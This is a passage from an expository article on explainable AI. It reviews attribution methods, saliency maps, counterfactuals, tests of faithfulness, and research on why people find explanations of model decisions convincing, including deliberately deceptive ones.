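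In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a simple model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. The test favored that ranking by design, because in a linear model the interventional score is defined as the effect of moving a feature from its average to the applicant's value.

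Their second experiment is more informative. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a type of model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it gave some credit to the dropped genes. A biologist deciding which genes to test next would want to know about the dropped genes, whereas the loan applicant would gain nothing from hearing about the payslip.

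A regulator might want both interventional and conditional scores. If a bank removes ethnicity from its data but other features stand in for it, ethnicity gets an interventional score of zero but may get a large conditional score. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to detect this kind of bias, though they add that a simple correlation analysis can also find stand-ins.

### Saliency maps

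A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that affect an image classifier's output. The basic version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and unlike LIME it requires access to the network's internals. Given an image I₀ and a class c such as "husky", the software computes the gradient

w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀,

which is the rate at which the score for that class, S_c, changes as each pixel changes. A single backward pass through the network gives the rate for every pixel. The software ignores whether each rate is positive or negative, keeps the largest of a pixel's three colour values, and shows the results as brightness. The bright pixels are those where the smallest change would alter the score the most.

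A pixel's gradient measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a score is three times the brightness of one pixel, and that pixel is black, with brightness 0. The pixel contributes nothing, but its gradient is 3. Now suppose the score rises with brightness up to 0.5 and is flat after that. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is 0, although blacking out the pixel would reduce the score to 0. In both cases the map correctly shows the effect of tiny changes, but a viewer who reads it as showing how much each pixel contributed would be mistaken.

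Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, though their network had never been trained to locate objects. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is, but they don't show what the network did with the object's pixels. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* illustrates this with two heat maps of one photograph of a husky that look essentially the same, although one is for the class "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute". Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which looks convincing on its own.

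### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "With $2,000 more monthly income, you would have been approved." This is exactly true of the points card, where the extra income would raise the applicant's score from 36 to 40. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such statements because people can act on them without learning how the model works.

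The software searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x and gets the desired output y′. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d is a measure of distance, and it raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of d largely determines which explanation the applicant receives. The refused applicant could have reached 40 points with $2,000 more income, a debt ratio 4 percentage points lower or one late payment fewer. In raw units, these changes are 2,000, 4 and 1, so the late payment is the closest. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies. If incomes typically vary by $1,500, debt ratios by 10 points and late payments by 1, the distances become 1.33, 0.4 and 1, and the software will report the debt ratio instead.

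They saw the same effect in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam (LSAT) score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they used raw distances, the results included earlier grade averages of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. After rescaling the distances, they got usable sentences, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For the two black students among the five examples, the changes also included switching their race to white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race.

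The three white students' sentences were true and mentioned only the exam, but a white student who concluded that the network didn't use race would have been wrong. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race mattered, but that the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

The smallest change by distance may not be the easiest to make, either. Rudin notes that only the applicant knows whether saving money or finding a better-paid job would be harder, and even the applicant may be wrong. Freiesleben and König add that the purpose of the explanation affects which features the search should include. An explanation such as "if you were ten years younger" doesn't help someone decide what to do next, but it is necessary for someone who suspects age discrimination.

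### The case for avoiding explanations

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should not be explaining black boxes at all. The argument has six steps.

1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates the first.
2. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, because the simpler model could replace it.
3. So wherever people do need the black box, its explanation is wrong for some inputs.
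4. People cannot tell which inputs those are, so they cannot rely on the explanation in a given case, or on the black box.
5. Developers can usually build an inherently interpretable model that is about as accurate.
6. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

Rudin supports the fourth step by observing that an explanation which agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. Even an explanation that always matches the model's outputs may be inaccurate, because it may use different features. Many models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, so an imitation could reproduce their predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the models don't contain. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it analysed COMPAS,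 a commercial risk tool that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Because COMPAS is a trade secret, Rudin can claim only that it may not depend on race.

The fifth step relies on comparisons between complex models and simpler ones. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Longer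 forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect more such results. A limited set of data usually allows many different models to predict about equally well, and the more varied these models are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Rudin acknowledges that even when a good simple model is likely to exist, finding it can be a very hard computing problem.

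### Replies to Rudin

The idea that an explanation imitates the model fits LIME better than it fits the other methods. A counterfactual states what the model would output for one altered input, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it. A gradient is exact at the point where the software computes it. Freiesleben and König argue more generally that an explanation has to be simple, so it will leave out much of the model, but it can still be right about the aspect it describes. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that a completely faithful explanation usually has to be the whole model, and they settled for one that is faithful near the input being explained.

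This answers the claim that explanations must be wrong, but not the worry behind it, since the white students' sentences were accurate and still left out race. Freiesleben and König recommend using several methods, because a model might be built to fool one of them but not all of them all the time. A developer can do that, but a refused applicant will probably get only one explanation, chosen by the bank.

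The claim about accuracy is strongest for the kind of data a bank holds, with named columns such as income and late payments. Rudin grants that for images and speech the choice of algorithm does affect performance. Some image classifiers have been made partly readable. One classifies a photographed bird by how closely its parts resemble those of birds it saw in training. Rudin describes such networks as about as accurate as the ones they came from. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) are less hopeful in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. They say that basic readable models such as decision trees cannot compete with pre-trained language models, and that insurers and lenders usually lack the staff to design anything better. The staff shortage is a practical obstacle, and the FICO result suggests that a lender with the right staff would lose little accuracy. Rudin proposes that any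 organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so that the difference is measured in each case instead of debated in general.

Finally, people can misread a model that was designed to be readable. Madsen and colleagues give the example of attention, a component of language-processing networks that takes a weighted average of intermediate quantities, one for each word. Researchers read each weight as the importance of its word. But in the older networks that Madsen and colleagues discuss, an earlier layer, itself a black box, has already mixed information between words, so a large weight at "not" may reflect information from neighbouring words.

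People can misjudge a model's effects even when they can read all of it. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which models that mainly used features people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racially biased. Inspecting each feature of such a model would have falsely reassured people.

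## How faithfulness is tested, and how the methods fare

To check whether "Your debt ratio counted most against you" is faithful, the bank would have to compare it with the network's actual reasons, but it needs the explanation because it has no list of those reasons. Anyone can check an explanation of the points card's decision by adding up the points, but for a network, researchers have to use a measurable stand-in that should match the network's reasons if certain assumptions hold.

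### Deleting the important features

A deletion test treats an explanation as a ranking of features by importance. The researcher replaces the highest-ranked feature with a neutral value, such as the average, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The researcher then continues down the list, replacing one feature at a time. If the ranking is faithful, the first few deletions should change the output a lot. For photographs, the researcher covers patches in the order the saliency map ranks them.

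The test assumes that the output changes because the model has lost information it relied on. But the output may also change because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. On the points card, each late payment takes off 10 points and applicants lose 5 on average, so the neutral value is half a late payment, which no real applicant has. The card can still calculate a score, and the refused applicant's rises from 36 to 41, but nobody knows in advance how a network would respond. Photographs with grey squares over them are even less like real inputs.

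Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reduced this problem by covering each patch with a blurred copy of itself. They found that two kinds of saliency map, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, clearly beat the plain gradient and also beat Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of one layer after another until it reaches the pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

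Deletion tests can also favour a method by construction, as the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues favoured interventional scores.

### Deleting and retraining

One remedy for strange inputs is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test that does this, called "remove and retrain", or ROAR. The researcher computes a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets, deletes the pixels that each map ranks highest, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels were important.

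The paper acknowledges a flaw in ROAR: the retrained network may work differently from the one the maps explain. For example, the lender's model approves everyone with a job and ignores payslips, although the two always go together, so an explanation that names only the job is faithful. But if the researcher deletes the job column and retrains, the new model will use payslips and lose no accuracy, and ROAR would count that explanation as worthless.

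*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR comparison on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy held up until 70 percent of the pixels were gone, but it fell sooner with four other methods. At face value, the first three methods gave their highest rankings to the pixels that mattered least to a network's accuracy.

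The same experiment gives a reason for caution, because smoothing the maps from the researchers' own method improved its score to match the best. Smoothing doesn't involve the network, so it cannot add information about what the network computed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) makes the objection general by proving that maps containing less information about the model can get better ROAR scores, and in its experiments blurring often improved the score. A likely reason is that a new network can guess isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas removing a solid block removes the whole shape.

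### Models with a known answer

Researchers who design the task themselves can know what a good model must rely on. The DARPA team did this when it planted faults in its StarCraft helper. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did it for images by adding a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, and each was 99 percent accurate. A correct map should highlight the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced such maps.

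In a harder version, each image combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon. Five kinds of object, including espresso, determined the correct label, and five others, including baboons, were irrelevant. Both methods again highlighted the relevant half.

This kind of test assumes that the network learned the rule its designers intended, which is a safe assumption at 99 percent accuracy. But the network for paired photographs was right only about 77 percent of the time, so it may have relied on the wrong object in some images. For those images, a map highlighting the right object would be unfaithful. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists largely of example maps. Success on an artificial task may not carry over to real ones, since picking out a rectangle beside a digit is much easier than sorting out hundreds of correlated features in a loan network.

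### Predicting the model's decisions

Simulatability tests use people, or a program standing in for them. The measure is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

where accuracy is the share of new cases on which the person correctly predicts the model's output. If a loan officer can predict 70 of the network's next 100 decisions unaided and 82 after studying some explanations, the gain is 0.12. This is close to what Gunning wanted to measure when he asked whether users could predict what a system would do.

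Some tests ask people to predict a model's decisions from an explanation, on the assumption that they predict better when they know what the model relies on. They often do, but they can also predict well from a false explanation. In Rudin's example, a rule based on race imitates a model that uses only age and criminal history. An explanation can also reveal the decision, as "Refused because of your debt ratio" does, so participants must predict cases other than the one explained.

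A low gain is just as hard to interpret. If the officer already predicts 95 decisions in 100 correctly, no explanation can add more than 0.05. An exact account of 200 weighted features would probably add nothing, because people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, according to research cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The gain therefore depends on both the explanation's faithfulness and the reader's ability to use it.

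### Scrambling the network

The best-known test of saliency maps sets a lower standard and checks only whether the maps depend on the network at all. Many maps roughly outline the object in a photograph, but an edge detector can do that without any network, by marking sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who ran the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some maps looked strikingly like an edge detector's output.

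One test compares a trained network's saliency map with maps drawn as the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The replacement proceeds one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, until no learned weights remain. If the map explains what the network learned, it should change along the way.

A second test used another network, trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. It memorised over 95 percent of its training labels but could only guess on new images. Suppose a network were trained this way on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps matched those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not show how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

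Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and its hybrid with Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Viewers could still make out a bird after several blocks of the network were scrambled, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was unrelated to the original almost as soon as the scrambling began. A map that shows only the size of each score hides this change.

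*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated parts of this and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to scrambling. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet.

### The dispute over scrambling

Yona and Greenfeld built their artificial tasks to challenge this test. An ordinary picture of a digit contains nothing else, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and correct maps of the random and trained networks can look alike. In their tasks, a trained network must ignore part of the picture, and Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. So its maps do depend on the weights, and its earlier failure was partly due to the images.

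Binder and colleagues criticised the way the test measures change. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps partly by structural similarity, a score for two images A and B that, for each patch, is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)].

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the second factor. The test then records a large change, which counts as a pass. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would score about as well as possible. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which may be partly why they did well.

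Their other objection concerns partial scrambling. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the layers above cannot make the output depend on the lake. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after. When Binder and colleagues scrambled only the top of an image network, the lake and the grass stayed dark. In a network whose design lets signals skip layers, they found that even the output scores before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated.

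This explains why a good map may change only a little when part of the network is intact. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation better accounts for the final stage of the original test, where the Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same even though every weight was random. Both papers accept that an explanation must depend on the model, and Adebayo and colleagues are still right to warn that a neat outline of a bird is no evidence that a network learned anything about birds. But the test cannot rank the methods that pass it, and it gives the opposite result to the deletion test for Guided Backpropagation.

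### When the methods disagree

In practice, people rarely run these tests and instead compare one explanation with another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

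The data scientists looked mainly at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both top-k lists.

Researchers applied six explanation methods to models for four sets of data: reoffending scores, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was usually below 0.1. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of only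 0.001.

Feature agreement looked somewhat better on the reoffending data, but the measure overstates how well the methods agree there. The data has seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top five, so any two lists share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

On the reoffending data, the gradient methods fell into two groups that disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The first group measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second estimates how much the feature contributed, so at least some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models also cause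 the methods to produce explanations that are false in different ways, since disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple regression. Their results cannot separate the effects of these two causes.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP 67 percent of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7 percent. About a third of the time, they gave a general reason for preferring the method, such as its theory or a more recent publication date. About another third of the time, they preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition, that is, the more plausible one.

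Only 14 participants described how they handled disagreements between explanations at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86 percent (12 people).

Agreement between methods would not show that their explanations are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers adjust the amount of disagreement when they train a model. Such a model may be simpler and easier to explain correctly, but because the developer has arranged the agreement, it is poor evidence that the explanations are right. Krishna and colleagues also note research showing that whoever builds a model can manipulate the explanations that standard methods give of it.

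### An impossibility theorem

The evidence against attribution methods so far has come from particular networks and data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves a more general limit. The score that a method gives to feature j of input x in model f is written Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ, where the baseline μ is the group of inputs with which the method compares x. The theorem covers methods with two properties.

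A method is complete if the scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone:

Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = Φ(fⱼ, μⱼ, xⱼ).

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. People often use them to find out how the model behaves near x. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a network reacts to a marker on an X-ray. The theorem shows that for such questions the scores may be no better than guessing.

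Suppose, for example, that two models score applicants only by monthly income, and that the applicants are evenly divided among incomes of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000.

| Monthly income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| $3,800 | 48 | 52 |
| $4,000 | 50 | 50 |
| $4,200 | 52 | 48 |
| $6,000 | 50 | 50 |

Both models give an average score of 40 and give an applicant who earns $4,000 a score of 50, so any complete method must attribute 50 − 40 = +10 to income in both. But a $200 raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts under model B. The +10 reflects how the applicant compares with people who earn much more or much less, not what happens at $4,200. When a model has more features, linearity lets the same construction work for each one.

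Bilodeau and colleagues put this in terms of a hypothesis test. Let g₀ and g₁ be two ways the model might behave when feature j moves by up to δ in either direction, such as rising and falling. A person sees only the attribution scores and answers "g₁" with probability h. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave like g₀, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models that behave like g₁. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any rule h,

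specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. It requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near x than further away, as ordinary neural networks can, and a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood of x.

A result about the "lowest probability over all models" might depend on models that training never produces. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they show that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test inputs,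 moved each feature they tested by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded how the networks responded.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the feature mattered. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to chance, but this result is less informative because the experiment treated single pixels as features, while a doctor reading a saliency map looks at whole regions.

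Despite the theorem, all these methods recover the model's behaviour if it is linear, and the gradient gives the right answer if the change is tiny enough. SHAP also still divides up the gap between the model's output and its average output, as defined. But it is a mistake to infer from a positive score that more of the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second inference to decide which eligibility rules had no effect on survival.

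For local questions they recommend running the model on altered inputs and looking at the result. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90 percent takes an estimated total of about 20,000 runs. A bank can do either test, but the refused applicant cannot run the bank's network and has to rely on what the bank reports.

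### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. Some spots were bound to match by chance, because the analysis tested a great many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

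In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Méloux and colleagues argue that research on explaining AI has a similar problem, because its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Most of their evidence comes from other people's work. For attribution, they cite the scrambling experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who tested sparse autoencoders. These break a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at once, which researchers then try to name. Some components looked meaningful even in language models with random weights. Researchers have found similar problems with causal analyses, which alter a network's internal quantities and track how the output changes.

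The new experiments test probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some fact, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's internal quantities. When Méloux and colleagues fed 300 reviews to a language network with random weights, a probe still predicted the verdicts better than chance. A random network mixes up its input without erasing it, so information about the words survives. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

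Their remedy is to run the same analysis on random copies of the network. Let T measure how well an explanation fits, for example the accuracy of a probe. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies whose T is at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

Comparing probes on a trained network with probes on random copies of it filters out some findings and keeps others. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers passed this test. For the locations of places, probes on the final layers of another language model clearly outperformed probes on its random copies.

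The failures should be interpreted with a little caution, because a single random copy that does as well by chance can make a layer miss the usual 5 percent threshold. With the 20 random copies used in these experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and one such copy raises it to 0.095.

This test avoids one weakness of the scrambling test because it compares how well explanations fit rather than how similar they look. But someone still has to choose T. For attribution, Méloux and colleagues suggest using the correlation between the scores and the effects of changing the features. Changing the features brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs.

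They regard the comparison with random networks as a very low bar. Their larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical hypothesis, with stated uncertainty. Researchers would first specify a distribution μ of questions about the model, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest expected error,

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)], with the question q drawn from μ.

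If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers cannot distinguish between them with the questions they asked and should report them all. For example, "it approves people with jobs" and "it approves people with payslips" both correctly predict what the lender's model does for every real applicant. Asking about more real applicants would not help a researcher choose between them, but asking about someone with a job and no payslip would.

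Méloux and colleagues believe most common explanation tasks have such ties, which is why results vary so much with small choices of data and settings. They support this claim with examples from the literature, but leave establishing which tasks have a single best answer to future work. They also describe the impossibility theorem as applying to all attribution methods, although it covers only the complete and linear ones.

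## Why people find explanations convincing

The refused applicant who is told "Your debt ratio counted most against you" can judge that explanation only by whether it sounds right, because the applicant can't test it by deleting features from the bank's network or scrambling its weights. Krishna and colleagues found that specialists often rely on the same feeling when choosing between conflicting explanations. Psychologists were studying what makes explanations feel right long before AI systems explained anything to the public, although their most famous experiment is also one of the weakest.

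### The photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment at a New York university. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which gave no information because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more.

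| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing if the request comes with any reason. They consider what the reason is only when the favour takes some effort, and then an empty reason no longer makes them more likely to agree.

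Later writers tended to drop the part about large favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation, and a 2023 business book credits the power of the word "because". The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), objects to these retellings and to the data. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, and with the empty reason 14 people agreed instead of nine. Gelman puts the difference at 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 14. That just passes the usual threshold of two standard errors, but Langer and colleagues could have compared their groups in many ways, and in small samples some comparison will often pass by luck. The estimate of how much more the empty reason helps with small favours than with large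 ones is also 33 points, but its standard error is 19, so it doesn't pass the threshold.

Gelman searched for replications and found a partial one, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In the first of its four studies, with 82 people, "because I don't want to wait" got less agreement than "because I feel really sick", so people were paying attention to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, though Folkes had changed the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a reasonable reading of their table, but it is a much weaker claim than that any reason will do.

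### The feeling of understanding

People also overestimate how well they understand things, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to write the account. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

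This result has held up far better than the photocopier finding. *Too humble for words* reports that such experiments consistently find the drop, and other researchers have reported the illusion in novices, experts and children. One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An applicant who reads the bank's sentence learns which number to improve and could easily mistake that for knowing how the network decides. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as people get more of their answers from AI, partly because they may assume that a shallow explanation from an authoritative source is deep. The experiments suggest that asking users to spell out the mechanism may expose gaps that would be missed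 by asking whether they understand the explanation.

Vocabulary can have a similar effect. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, gave three groups, one of them experts, explanations of psychological phenomena. Some explanations were good and others were circular. Some also contained neuroscience that was irrelevant to the argument, mostly because it only restated the phenomenon in terms of the brain. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the two non-expert groups also found explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience, especially when the explanations were circular.

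Other researchers have replicated this finding often enough to estimate the size of the effect. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists an exact replication from 2015 and two conceptual ones that used mock news articles, all of which confirmed the finding. In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) pooled the literature, 60 experiments from 28 publications, and found a mild effect that varied a good deal between studies. It was stronger when participants could compare the same text with and without neuroscience. Brain images have a much weaker effect. Michael and colleagues (2013) concluded after ten experiments that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. Neuroscience text does not always make explanations more convincing either. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of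 neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found that students in a class designed to alert them to the problem gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the neuroscience.

The pooled effect was also larger when researchers asked people how satisfied they were with an explanation than when they asked how convincing it was or had mock jurors reach a verdict. Satisfaction seems easier to shift than decisions, which is awkward for explainable AI because researchers often measure its success with satisfaction ratings. Neuroscience is one of several things that raise these ratings. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also like explanations that are longer, list more causes, or add an empty label for the thing being explained.

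### Explanations with nothing behind them

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which convey no information, could affect users' trust in an intelligent system about as much as real ones (reported in Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023, *My, my, how can I resist you?*).

Spillner and colleagues tested explanations that sounded informative but had no connection to any model. Their 80 participants each read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, heard 20 seconds of each song, and guessed whether it had finished first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The researchers had scripted these predictions themselves, to be right half the time and to contradict about half of each participant's correct guesses. For 40 of the participants, each prediction came with an explanation that ChatGPT had written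 around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. One explanation claimed that the line suggested perseverance that would "resonate with many people".

Participants switched to the AI's answer in about 8 percent of the cases where it differed from their own, whether or not they saw its baseless explanations. Slightly fewer people switched at least once with explanations (seven) than without (ten). Yet those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI. Their median score on a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2 was −0.22, compared with −0.55 for those who saw none.

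None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any of them (70 percent correct against 63), so it had less reason to switch. In answers to the open questions, most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, and no participant pointed out that the researchers had described the AI as trained only on artist, country and lyrics.

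### Explanations built to deceive

Lakkaraju and Bastani ran an early test of deliberate deception in 2020, when the usual explanation was still a list of features or rules. According to Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, they gave 47 law students explanations that disguised an unfair model for bail decisions, and the students trusted the model more as a result. Jin and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that explanations of the same model can all score well on truthfulness and still differ in how fair they make it look.

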